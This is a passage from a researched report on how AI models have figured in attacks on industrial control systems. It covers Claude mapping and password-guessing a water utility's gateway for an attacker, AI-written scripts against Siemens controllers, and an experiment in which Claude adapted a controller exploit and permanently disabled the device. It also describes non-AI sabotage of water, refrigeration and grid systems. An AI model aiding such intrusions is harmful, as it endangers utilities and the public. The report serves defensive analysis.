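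The claim that Claude had no "ICS/OT-specific context" means only that the attacker supplied none. Claude's training had almost certainly included plenty of text about industrial software, and it could look up the manufacturer's documentation. A SCADA product on a water utility's network is a strong clue to anyone who knows the term. An industrial engineer would have spotted it at once, so Claude's contribution was ordinary specialist knowledge that the attacker lacked.

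It is less clear who decided to try the passwords. Dragos says Claude executed the attempt, while HEAL Security says Claude recommended it and reproduces a reply in which Claude named the gateway as the most promising next step. Both accounts can be true if Claude proposed the step, the attacker accepted and Claude then ran it. But the attacker had prepared lists of approved command patterns before the campaign began, so Claude may not have needed new permission for every action, and the attacker may have accepted this one simply by not intervening.

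After the second failure, the attacker turned to other targets. The intrusion counts as supervised on the four-level scale because a person chose the organisation, ordered the survey and decided what to do when the attempt failed, while Claude did most of the technical work. Although nobody had mentioned the gateway, the attack was not unprompted, because the attacker was already using Claude against the utility that owned it.

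The AI in Dragos's report targeted the login page of a gateway, and the company's own analysis concludes that autonomous attacks on infrastructure do not yet appear in the activity it investigates. Dragos was less careful on a page advertising the report, where it wrote that an AI had "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted industrial control systems".

### Whether one case can support Dragos's two conclusions

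Dragos concluded in May 2026 that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities", but that they make OT more visible to attackers who are already inside an office network.

The first conclusion is well supported as a description of the Monterrey attack, but the case does not support it as a general claim about what models can do. Claude used public techniques throughout, including password guessing, which is one of the oldest. The attack ended at a login page, so Claude never had the chance to command a controller or study a pumping station. Dragos also drew on its other investigations, but those too record only what attackers have done with models, and the models may be able to do much more if asked.

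Dragos's conclusion may also not apply to today's models. The attacker used models from last winter, and *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes later tests in which Claude helped develop attacks on a type of controller that water utilities use. Those tests did not involve attacks on working plants.

A single case supports the second conclusion better, because one clear example is enough to show that a model can point an uninformed intruder towards OT, though not how often this happens. Gambit found the campaign because the attacker had left his records exposed, and more careful attackers may use models differently. Researchers would need many more sets of logs like these to count the intrusions in which the attacker ignored a gateway the model had found, or in which the model missed one.

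Further cases may come from ordinary criminal break-ins at utilities. Codekeeper's *Claude AI Used to Run Nearly Every Stage* describes a later Gambit investigation of a suspected ransomware affiliate who used Claude Code against at least eight organisations, including an Australian energy utility. The affiliate broke into remote-access equipment, stole passwords and copied databases. Dragos expects a model to steer this kind of intruder towards OT, so logs from such break-ins would be a good test of its prediction.

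The amount of time the model saved is also uncertain. Dragos says that a person takes considerably longer to map and rank an unfamiliar network than the few hours it took here, but it gives no figure for comparison. An attacker without OT knowledge could also have searched for the product's name and learned what it did in minutes. The model's more important effect may be that it singled out a product the attacker might never have thought to look up among hundreds of machines.

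In Monterrey, an attacker without specialised OT knowledge found a gateway but failed to open it. Some commentators have gone well beyond what this case supports. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need" such knowledge. Even if the Monterrey attacker had got in, he would have needed process knowledge to cause damage deliberately, and the case doesn't show whether Claude could have supplied it. Claude's opinion of the gateway is also untested, because nobody got far enough to learn what an intruder could have controlled through it.

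Dragos's main advice to utilities is that prevention alone is no longer enough and that they should also monitor their OT networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and prevention stopped the attack at Monterrey, but the advice is still reasonable. Anyone watching would easily notice two large batches of password guesses against an industrial gateway, and a utility with a weaker password would have had little other warning.

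## Reaching and commanding industrial controllers

The Monterrey attacker could not get past a password-protected industrial gateway. Many plants have no such barrier between their controllers and the internet. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026), CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed US water and wastewater systems that attackers targeted in July 2026, and some of the attacks disrupted operations.

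An attacker who can exchange messages with a controller can send it commands it already accepts, or exploit a flaw in its software to make it run the attacker's own code. An AI model might help with either, because it can explain unfamiliar equipment to someone who wants to send commands and do some of the slow technical work of exploiting a flaw.

### Why attackers have rarely needed a software flaw

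Engineers routinely use the manufacturer's programming software to make changes to controllers over the network. They can copy a controller's program, edit it and load it back, change the values the program uses, and stop or start the controller. If the controller has no password, or still has its factory password, an attacker can do all of this with the same software, without exploiting a vulnerability.

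Exploiting a flaw takes more work but can give the attacker more control. The attacker sends a message that uses a programming mistake to make the controller run the attacker's own instructions, which aren't limited to the functions the manufacturer provided. Earlier research by the industrial security company Forescout showed that code running inside a controller can reach equipment deeper in the network and interfere with safety logic. In one scenario, its researchers worked out how an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge.

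Few attackers have needed that much control. Forescout notes that several well-known industrial attacks relied on legitimate engineering protocols. A command usually works on every controller in a product family, while an exploit often has to fit one model and software version. A faulty exploit can also crash the device, which may alert the operators and end the attacker's access. Commands sent through ordinary engineering software look more like routine work, and they are enough to stop a pump or lock out the staff.

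### The scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued a Siemens advisory on 19 August 2026. Copia, which sells software for managing controller code, described it as the first US joint advisory to make attackers' use of AI against industrial systems its central finding.

The attackers found exposed controllers through online services that catalogue internet-connected devices. They used a model to write scripts from public information about the controllers, then combined the scripts with existing open-source code for communicating with the controllers. The resulting tools looked like ordinary monitoring software but could read and change a controller's memory, settings and control program. The attackers also took advantage of controllers that had only a factory password or very weak protection.

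The targets covered the whole S7 family, including safety controllers, which are meant to shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. The agencies listed six sectors as the most targeted: critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. They thought defence manufacturers, which use the same controllers, could also become targets. Some owners may not know they are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote access.

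Much of what the agencies describe is the misuse of commands that the controllers accept, although the agencies call the tools "exploitation scripts". 1898 & Co., an industrial security consultancy, points out that the advisory names no new vulnerability. The agencies say that the attackers were developing exploits for known flaws, but they don't describe one working on a victim's controller.

The attackers both read data from controllers and wrote data to them. The writes are the most worrying observation in the advisory, because changing a value in a working controller can change what the equipment does. The agencies don't say which values the attackers changed or whether anyone at a plant noticed an effect. They suggest that the writes may have been reconnaissance, a test of the tools or preparation for a later attack.

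The agencies inferred from this pattern that the attackers were learning which techniques worked on which controller models and studying the plants in order to disrupt them later. This would closely resemble the second stage of an industrial attack in Assante and Lee's model, except that these attackers were testing on their victims' controllers instead of their own equipment. Such testing gives defenders a better chance of catching them, and the agencies recommended watching for connections at odd hours and changes that match no work order. Other motives are possible. A curious amateur might also read data from exposed controllers, but would have less reason to disguise the tools used.

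The advisory leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the scale of the threat. It names no victims, reports no damage, and doesn't identify the attackers or give the number of controllers they tried or reached. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI summarised the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that several of the agencies referred reporters' questions to the White House and the NSA, which had not answered by publication.

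### How the agencies could know that a model wrote the scripts

The agencies also don't explain how they established that the scripts were AI-generated. Polish investigators gave their reasons for a similar finding after attackers used malware against manufacturing and energy facilities in Poland on 29 December 2025. Copia reports that CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, concluded that a language model had probably generated one function in a script. The function differed from the rest of the script in structure, style and indentation, and it contained comments that a human developer would be unlikely to write.

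That argument is fairly modest. It covers a single function, and style is an imperfect clue because a person can edit a model's code or imitate it. Conversations between the attacker and the model, like those Gambit recovered in the Mexican case, would be much stronger evidence, as would records from an AI company. The US agencies may have such evidence and good reasons to keep it secret, but outsiders can't tell.

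Even proof that a model wrote the scripts would not show how much it helped the attackers, because an experienced industrial programmer might use a model only to save typing. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. Checking this claim requires knowing what these attackers could do without a model, and the agencies give no information about their skills.

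Several practitioners find the agencies' claim plausible. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that attackers might once have had to buy a device or study its manuals before targeting it. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that AI had shortened the path from a published vulnerability to a working script for people who could not previously have written one.

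AI models probably do make it easier for beginners to command industrial controllers. The open-source code handles the hardest part, communicating with the controller in its own protocol, and a model can easily write a short program around it. But the model's contribution is limited, because a competent programmer with no industrial background could have used the same code and its documentation, though it might have taken days.

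### The campaign linked to Iran

The evidence of actual disruption is much better for another campaign. Seven US government bodies attributed it to a group affiliated with Iran in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026), an advisory they published in April and expanded in July.

Since at least March 2026, the group had disrupted controllers at organisations in several sectors, including local government, water and energy. Its targets included equipment from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. The attackers used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to the controllers and copied the project files, which contain the control programs. They then altered or deleted parts of the control logic and falsified the readings on operators' screens.

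Some of the changes disabled alarms and shutdown logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one victim, the FBI found that the attackers had kept the normal control program but added instructions that overrode the process's safety limits. The agencies reported operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

The attackers did not need a secret software flaw. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises a November report by Palo Alto Networks. According to the report, CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, spent 18 months building a network of more than 65 rented machines. Many ran Windows with genuine engineering software installed, so their traffic resembled an engineer's normal session. From March to June 2026, one server gained support for another family of industrial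 equipment or software every month.

Attacks on water systems drew wide attention at the end of July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a coordinated attack on more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota. By early August, at least a dozen states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. American University describes a 30 July FBI and EPA notice about Rockwell controllers connected directly to the internet. The attackers had changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which can lock out their operators.

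The number of victims is uncertain. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) combines press reports with analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its counts include 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and three in Georgia, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). CISA's figure of more than 100 for July is probably higher because it includes targeted systems where no attack became public.

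The attacks caused limited disruption. Some operators temporarily lost the ability to monitor their systems, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that some had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that in some towns the attacks affected water pressure and officials advised residents to boil their water.

Officials were slower to assign blame for the water attacks than for the campaign that began in March. US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attack, but their agencies had not reached a firm conclusion when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on it. President Trump blamed Minnesota's government. On 12 August, the US government had still not officially named a culprit, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). In December, Geller's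 *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) reported that the group behind earlier attacks on US water utilities had begun a new campaign against water and energy systems in the United States and Britain.

The evidence for the British incident is thinner. Axios cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown, which did not affect the country's wider power supply. Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents, but noted that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown.

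### Whether AI played a part in the Iranian campaign

Public accounts do not establish that the campaign involved AI. The seven US bodies describe the attackers' techniques in some detail without mentioning AI. The August advisory describes AI-generated scripts but does not link them to Iran.

Some news reports linked the scripts more closely to the water attacks. Axios wrote that the scripts were aimed at a device that had "played a key role" in those attacks. This is true of programmable logic controllers in general, but the scripts targeted Siemens models, while the FBI and EPA notice of 30 July concerned Rockwell controllers. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) also presented the advisory alongside the earlier warnings about Iran.

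The Iranian group had also targeted one of the Siemens S7 lines, so a connection is possible, but shared targets are weak evidence because anyone on the internet can find the same exposed controllers. The methods also differed. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury described attackers using the manufacturers' software, while the August advisory concerned custom scripts built on open-source code.

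CyberAv3ngers had tried AI before. In a campaign that began in November 2023, the group compromised at least 75 devices made by the Israeli company Unitronics, many of them at US water systems and other infrastructure. *Influence and cyber operations: an update*, published in October 2024, described accounts that OpenAI linked to the group. Their users had asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment, including default passwords for controllers, and for help with scripts. OpenAI concluded that the answers gave them only limited help, of a kind they could have found with ordinary public tools.

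According to OpenAI, the group used a model to look up information and help write code, and nothing showed that the answers had led to a successful attack. By August 2026, US agencies were describing AI-generated tools that attackers had used to read from and write to controllers. This is a significant change in what investigators have observed, but it doesn't show that the same group progressed, because nobody has publicly identified the attackers in the later case.

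CyberAv3ngers' methods changed a great deal over the same period. In 2023, the group put slogans on operators' screens and loaded its own programs onto controllers. By 2026, it was editing victims' control programs and falsifying readings. The group consulted ChatGPT in 2024 and has probably kept using AI, but no published evidence shows that AI was responsible for the improvement. Eighteen months of preparation and access to the right engineering software could also explain it.

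### Forescout's attempt to adapt an exploit

In September 2026, Forescout published an experiment on the harder method, exploiting a flaw in a controller's software. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one controller from the German manufacturer WAGO. They asked Claude to adapt it to a related model, which they had in their laboratory along with a copy of its software. The flaw was publicly known, and an earlier security notice had listed the second model as vulnerable. Claude therefore had much less to do than an attacker who would have to find a flaw first.

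Forescout let Claude use analysis tools and test its code on the controller itself. The first model it used, Claude Sonnet 4.6, pointed to a different mistake in the software, which may be a previously unknown flaw. The researchers set it aside to investigate separately. In a later session, Claude misread the relevant part of the software and wrote an exploit that didn't work. With guidance, it eventually crashed the controller, which confirmed the flaw but did not give the researchers control of the device.

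Getting control took much longer. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could take in more material at once. They pointed it to the part of the software that contained the flaw and told it to ask for help when it was unsure. It still spent a long time on false leads before it and a researcher worked out why its attempts kept failing. This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees, not counting the researcher's time.

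Once Claude could run code on the controller, it produced two working payloads in 12 minutes. A payload is the part of an attack that runs after the exploit succeeds. These two were harmless and only made the controller send a signal over the network. The researchers then asked Claude to help build a program to control the controller remotely. While testing its ideas, Claude permanently disabled the controller.

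Forescout acknowledged that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, "while also keeping the PLC alive". It didn't run that comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much time the model saved or wasted. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the model "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how". A beginner using the same model would probably have got stuck, unable to recognise the false leads or supply the missing information.

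Forescout worries about scale. An expert attacking 20 related controllers may have to repeat much of the work for each one, whereas copies of a capable model could work on all of them at once. If the model no longer needed an expert's help, a cost of about $500 per controller would be trivial for a government and affordable for many criminals. Forescout expects attacks on controllers to need less human help over time, as attacks on ordinary software already do. This projection is reasonable, especially since the experiment didn't use Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber, the two frontier models that Forescout says find vulnerabilities at scale. But one exploit on one controller isn't enough evidence to tell how quickly the need for human help will fall.

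Forescout takes the 12-minute result as a sign that attackers may be able to automate much of what follows a successful exploit. But sending a signal is about the simplest thing a compromised controller can do, and Claude failed when the researchers asked for something more ambitious.

That failure would make a spy lose his access and might reveal him, but a saboteur might be satisfied with disabling the controller. Forescout, which sells security products for industrial networks, is more immediately concerned that an AI agent with permission to work on such equipment could make the same mistake on a controller that runs a real process.

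### How far the agencies and Dragos disagree

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA wrote of the Siemens activity, "This is not a theoretical risk". Three months earlier, Dragos had been more cautious about the Monterrey case, finding that the models had sped up known methods but had not created new industrial attack techniques, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

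Both statements can be true because the agencies were warning that attackers were already targeting American controllers, while Dragos was assessing what the models had contributed to a different attack. The agencies' evidence fits Dragos's description quite well, since the scripts relied on public information, known weaknesses and open-source code.

Dragos's finding offers limited reassurance, because a model can add to the danger just by helping more people learn the old techniques.

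The agencies' phrase is justified for attacks on exposed controllers, because the Iran-linked campaign had already disrupted plants. It would not be justified if taken to mean that AI-generated scripts have damaged equipment, which the agencies did not claim. Proctor went further than the agencies, telling Greig that the activity was the first half of an operation and that the second half "is cheap once the first half is done". His claim is true of locking operators out or stopping a pump, but not of deliberately damaging a particular machine, which requires knowledge of the industrial process.

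For most plant owners, whether a script can reach the controller matters more than who wrote it. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the main lesson was to "stop giving attackers a path to the critical system". Taking a controller off the open internet blocks the direct route both for a script written by a model and for an Iranian operator using the manufacturer's software. For Rockwell controllers, the agencies also advise setting a physical switch on the device to "run", which prevents anyone from changing the program over the network.

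## From access to physical damage

To do lasting damage to a machine such as a pump, rather than just stop it, an attacker needs knowledge of the industrial process and a way past the devices that protect the machine. The attacker must also keep the harmful change in place until the damage happens.

Attacks with any physical effect are still uncommon. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Its broad definition includes factories that stop because ransomware has locked the office computers. Ransomware gangs caused most of the cases. Governments and hacktivists, who often want the disruption for its own sake, caused only 14, but that was twice as many as the year before. Ginter's employer, Waterfall, sells equipment that isolates industrial networks, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks. But the count is probably too low,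 because it covers only public cases that the team felt sure of.

### What stands between a command and a broken machine

Process knowledge is an understanding of the machinery itself. Some of it is general, such as what ruins an industrial refrigeration compressor, and textbooks cover it. The rest is specific to one site, such as which valve a given signal moves, how big the tank is and what the operators would notice. Those details are in the site's drawings, its control programs and the memories of its staff.

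Attackers therefore put a lot of effort into collecting those details. According to ProcessOnline's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026), Dragos found that a group it calls Kamacite had mapped control loops across US infrastructure throughout 2025. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, said attackers were learning where commands come from, how they travel and where they could cause a physical effect.

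Safety systems are a separate obstacle. Engineers assume that controllers will fail and operators will make mistakes, so they install protection that depends on neither. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever signal the controller sends, and it cannot be reached over a network. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes an attempt in spring 2025 to disrupt a thermal power plant in Sweden. The country's civil defence minister said the plant's built-in protection had stopped it. He did not name the plant, and his description could fit either a mechanical device or a computer security measure.

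Protective systems often work by stopping the process, which may be all an attacker wants. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan sent a false alarm over the high-speed railway's radio system, and four trains made emergency stops and stood still for 48 minutes. An attacker who wants to cause physical damage has to defeat the protection first. The Iran-linked group had begun to do this when it overrode a US victim's safety limits.

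Staff can also take over by hand. In March 2026, ransomware reached the SCADA server of the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. Operators ran the plant manually for about 16 hours, until a replacement server was ready, and the city reported that the water had stayed safe. This works only if the owner has kept a manual alternative. Ginter and colleagues describe an attack that overwhelmed the Russian system for tracking animal products. Some meat plants switched to printed certificates, but others were too automated to do so and stopped work for several days.

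Industrial processes often change slowly enough for staff to react. A reservoir takes hours to drain, and a cold store takes hours to warm up. False readings can keep staff from noticing a problem, but they don't change the process itself. For instance, hackers whom US officials suspect of links to Iran changed the readings on fuel tank gauges in the United States, but not the amount of fuel in the tanks. Officials reported no physical damage.

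An attacker who doesn't understand an industrial process can still damage equipment. Kaspersky ICS CERT mentions an incident in Køge, Denmark, that ruptured a main pipeline. In 2025, attackers broke into waterworks in five Polish towns and in some cases changed how the equipment ran, which put the water supply at risk. A crude change may be enough to cause damage at a small utility with weak protection, but without process knowledge the attacker can't predict its effects well.

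### Destroyed compressors and malware that deleted itself

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* contrasts two cases from Kaspersky's review of attacks in the second quarter of 2026, one in which attackers destroyed expensive machinery and another in which the malware they produced did nothing.

The first took place at a large food producer in Israel. One morning in May, the office printers began printing threats, and employees found malware on the company's computers that was built to erase data. Then an engineer smelled smoke from the industrial freezers and found broken compressors and spoiled food, as NPR's *A new cold war* (2026) reports. The intruder had broken the compressors by interfering with the flow of refrigerant, and had changed the password on the central controller so that the operators could not manage the system.

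The repair was slow because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. Engineers had to rework the whole system and refill it with gas. Help Net Security reports that this work took most of a week. NPR reports that production stopped for more than a week, including the wait for parts from abroad.

Profero, the Israeli company that handled the response, blames Cyber Isnaad Front, a name used by Iranian military hackers. Profero's head, Omri Segev Moyal, bases the attribution on forensic data and the attackers' claims. The claims are weak evidence by themselves, since hackers sometimes take credit for other people's work. No published account mentions an AI model.

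Help Net Security concludes that the intruder understood refrigeration. This is plausible, but it is inferred from one destroyed system, and somebody who changed settings at random might also have wrecked a compressor. The lockout makes luck less likely, because it suggests that the intruder expected the operators to try to undo the change.

ZionSiphon, the malware in the second case, was aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Researchers at the security company Darktrace analyzed it and found that it could not attack anything. Before acting, the program checks whether it has reached an intended target, but an error in that check makes it delete itself.

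ZionSiphon would probably have failed even without the error. The function meant to disrupt the treatment process only added text to a settings file, and the code for communicating with industrial equipment was unfinished. The only component that worked spread the malware on USB sticks. Darktrace thinks an activated ZionSiphon could have done real damage, but that can only be true of a more complete version.

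ZionSiphon's makers may not have tried very hard to make it work. DomainTools Investigations' *Threat Intelligence Report* cites political messages in the program about attacking Israeli population centres, and suggests that the program may have been meant partly to frighten people. If so, its failure is weaker evidence of what its makers could have built.

Help Net Security also draws too sharp a contrast between the cases. ZionSiphon deleted itself because of a programming mistake that a water engineer would not necessarily have spotted. Only the missing payload suggests that its makers lacked process knowledge. AI models are already good at finding mistakes in code, so one could probably have repaired the target check. It is much less clear that a model could have shown the makers what to do inside a desalination plant they had never seen.

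Fast16, which researchers at SentinelLabs uncovered in 2026, shows that attackers with detailed process knowledge can sabotage engineering work without touching industrial equipment. Its main components date from 2005, five years before the discovery of Stuxnet. It spreads through Windows networks and falsifies the results of engineering simulations, so engineers would have received wrong answers with no sign of a fault. According to Symantec, one part acts only during simulations of the kind used in designing nuclear weapons. Very few organisations could have written Fast16 in 2005, because it took a rare understanding of the engineering more than programming skill.

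### Whether a model can supply the knowledge

Help Net Security overstates Claude's role when it argues that the gap began to close in Monterrey, where Claude supplied "exactly the ingredient that has been rationing this class of attack". Claude recognised a valuable gateway, which helps an intruder find the machinery, but nothing in the Monterrey logs shows it explaining how the machinery would fail, which the Israeli intruder needed to know.

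Kaspersky's researchers believe that industrial companies are typing their OT problems into public models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. This projection assumes that model providers keep the information and that attackers can extract it in a usable form.

Intruders can already take a shorter route by stealing a site's details and asking a model to read them, because models have learned a great deal of general engineering from textbooks and manuals. The Monterrey attacker did something similar with data about government servers. No public report describes a model turning a plant's stolen drawings into a command that damaged the plant. But models do both kinds of work this would take, interpreting technical documents and writing commands, so the barrier to causing damage is probably lower for a well-documented plant with common equipment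 than for an unusual one.

### The attack on French supermarkets

Common equipment also made the large-scale attack on French supermarkets possible. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, refrigerators warmed up in stores across France, and fresh food spoiled. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, relayed a first count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. Within days the total rose to roughly 700, and Kovacs (2026), in *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*, reported that the attackers had hit equipment sold under at least three brands.

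Most attention went to controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026) quotes the company's confirmation that the attack had affected a "limited number" of its systems, mostly older products. Danfoss did not say how many, but it said its own computer systems were unaffected, which fits an attack on the stores' controllers rather than on the manufacturer.

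The most detailed technical account comes from the French security company Sekoia, as summarised in IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026). The attackers changed the temperature and defrosting settings, and altered the alarms so that maintenance staff would not notice for hours. Altering the alarms shows some understanding of how a cold store works and how staff maintain it. Retail executives put the possible cost, including lost trade, in the tens of millions of euros.

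On 11 October, Sekoia counted more than 2,700 Danfoss systems that anyone on the internet could reach. About 1,700 were in France, and most ran outdated software with known flaws. The security company Claroty had already shown that a compromised controller could turn off the cooling while reporting normal temperatures to staff. When Martin wrote, nobody knew whether the attackers had used those flaws. Sekoia later caught somebody using a new attack method against decoy controllers it had put online. This proves that the method was in circulation, but not that it was used to get into the supermarkets' systems.

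On 9 November, France blamed Iran. The Paris prosecutor's office said the attack had been "carried out to serve a foreign power" (CBS News, *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*). *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) lists the evidence: network addresses that led to Iran, Farsi words in the traces the hackers left, and methods that matched earlier campaigns by Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A careful impostor could fake the Farsi words, and perhaps the addresses too. But the French government was evidently confident, since it rarely names a country after a cyberattack and this time also named three of the people it held responsible.

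A second wave, on the night of 1 to 2 November, affected refrigeration in about a dozen European countries. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) lists victims from Ireland to Romania and attempts against British meat processors. The same night, somebody reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service before staff intervened. Poireault notes that France's attribution to Iran does not cover the attack on the blood service.

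No published evidence shows that AI played a part in any of this. Poireault describes the French findings without mentioning a model or an agent. In *Breaking news* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the October attack "may have been facilitated by agents", but he gave no reason. Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026) provides more basis for the suspicion, because a model that can find such flaws could have helped the attackers. That doesn't show that one did, particularly since so many controllers already had known flaws.

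Practice is also a simpler explanation for the attackers' skill. French investigators link Shahid Kaveh to both CyberAv3ngers and Cyber Isnaad Front, which Profero blames for the attack on the Israeli food plant. If both attributions are right, the unit had been attacking refrigeration since at least May, so it had experience by October. A change that worked on one supermarket's controller would also have worked on hundreds of others like it.

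### The blackouts in Ukraine and the attack on Polish energy sites

Two cyberattacks have caused well-documented blackouts, both in Ukraine and before language models could have helped. One of them, on 23 December 2015, cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The intruders got into three regional electricity companies with malicious email attachments, then spent months inside their networks collecting passwords and learning how the operators worked. On the day of the attack, they used the companies' own control software to open the breakers while some operators watched the cursor move across their screens.

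The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They erased computers, damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Technicians still restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The companies had to run parts of their networks manually for much longer.

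The second blackout began shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016. It affected one transmission substation north of Kyiv and cut about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption at that hour. Power returned after a little over an hour. This time the attackers had written malware, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, that could send commands to the breakers itself, so people did not have to click through the operators' screens.

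The 2016 attackers may have meant to damage equipment as well as cut power. In 2019, Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, argued that they had tried to disable protective relays so that the equipment would be unprotected when operators rushed to restore power. That part of the malware failed because of coding mistakes. If Slowik is right, one of the world's most capable hacking groups knew enough about the industrial process to plan physical destruction but failed to carry it out.

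Nine years later, attackers targeted many small sites instead of one large one. On 29 December 2025, they struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska published an account a month later. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through poorly secured remote-access equipment, then erased data and damaged the software inside control devices. The farms lost contact with the local grid operator but kept producing electricity.

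The heat and power plant supplied heat to almost half a million people. Its security software blocked the program meant to erase the plant's computers. No customer anywhere lost electricity or heat, but the attack did lasting damage to the control equipment, some of which was beyond repair. Ginter and colleagues therefore class the attack as a near miss.

Estimates of the capacity at risk are rough. The technology news site BleepingComputer put it at about 1.2 gigawatts, or 5% of Poland's supply. The sites would have been producing less than that on the day of the attack, because solar panels generate little in late December.

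Investigators agree that Russia was probably behind the attack but disagree about which group carried it out. ProcessOnline reports that Dragos blames Electrum, its name for the group behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure matched that of a different group with Russian links.

The Polish attack is the only one of the three with any documented sign of AI, and the evidence is weak. CERT Polska thought a language model had probably written one function in a program for destroying files. The attackers used that program at the manufacturing company, not at the energy sites.

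### Why losing one site rarely blacks out a grid

A power grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, and the heavy rotating turbines and generators in power stations give it a small buffer. They all turn in step with the grid's frequency, 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe. When a power station suddenly drops out, the missing power comes from the energy stored in the machines still spinning, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

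The frequency starts to fall at this rate:

f0 · ΔP / (2 · E)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and E is the total energy stored in the spinning machines. The 2 is there because stored energy grows with the square of the speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its energy slows by about half a percent.

If a 50 Hz grid loses 1 GW of generation, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its spinning machines hold 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 150), or about 0.17 Hz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would reach 49 Hz after about six seconds. At that level, grids in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers automatically to save the rest of the system.

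The formula gives only the initial speed of the fall, before other equipment responds. The same grid would need to lose 3 GW at once for the frequency to start falling at 0.5 Hz per second. Grid operators pay the owners of power stations and batteries to raise output automatically when the frequency drops. The fastest of these reserves react in under a second, and together they are designed to stop the fall long before it becomes dangerous.

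Larger grids can also absorb much larger losses. Poland is part of the continental European grid, which stores far more energy than the 150 GW·s in the example and keeps reserves for the sudden loss of 3 GW. By that measure, the grid could have absorbed the loss of every site in the Polish attack. CERT Polska also concluded that the combined loss would not have destabilised the Polish system at the time.

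If the loss is larger than the reserves, it usually causes a partial blackout. On 9 August 2019, a lightning strike in Great Britain set off a series of failures that removed almost 1.9 GW of generation when the operator held reserves for about 1 GW. Protective equipment restored the balance between supply and demand by cutting off 1.1 million customers, who had power again within about 45 minutes.

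Two limitations make this calculation less reassuring. First, solar panels and most batteries have no heavy rotating parts, so a grid that relies on them has less stored energy unless its operator compensates. With half the stored energy, the frequency would fall twice as fast. Second, the formula covers only the balance between generation and demand, but a grid can also fail because lines overload or the voltage goes out of control.

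Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, and it was not restored everywhere until the next morning. An expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the blackout to rising voltage, which made generators disconnect one after another to protect themselves. Some politicians had suspected a cyberattack within hours, and a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage, but the Spanish government later reported that it had found no sign of an attack on the grid.

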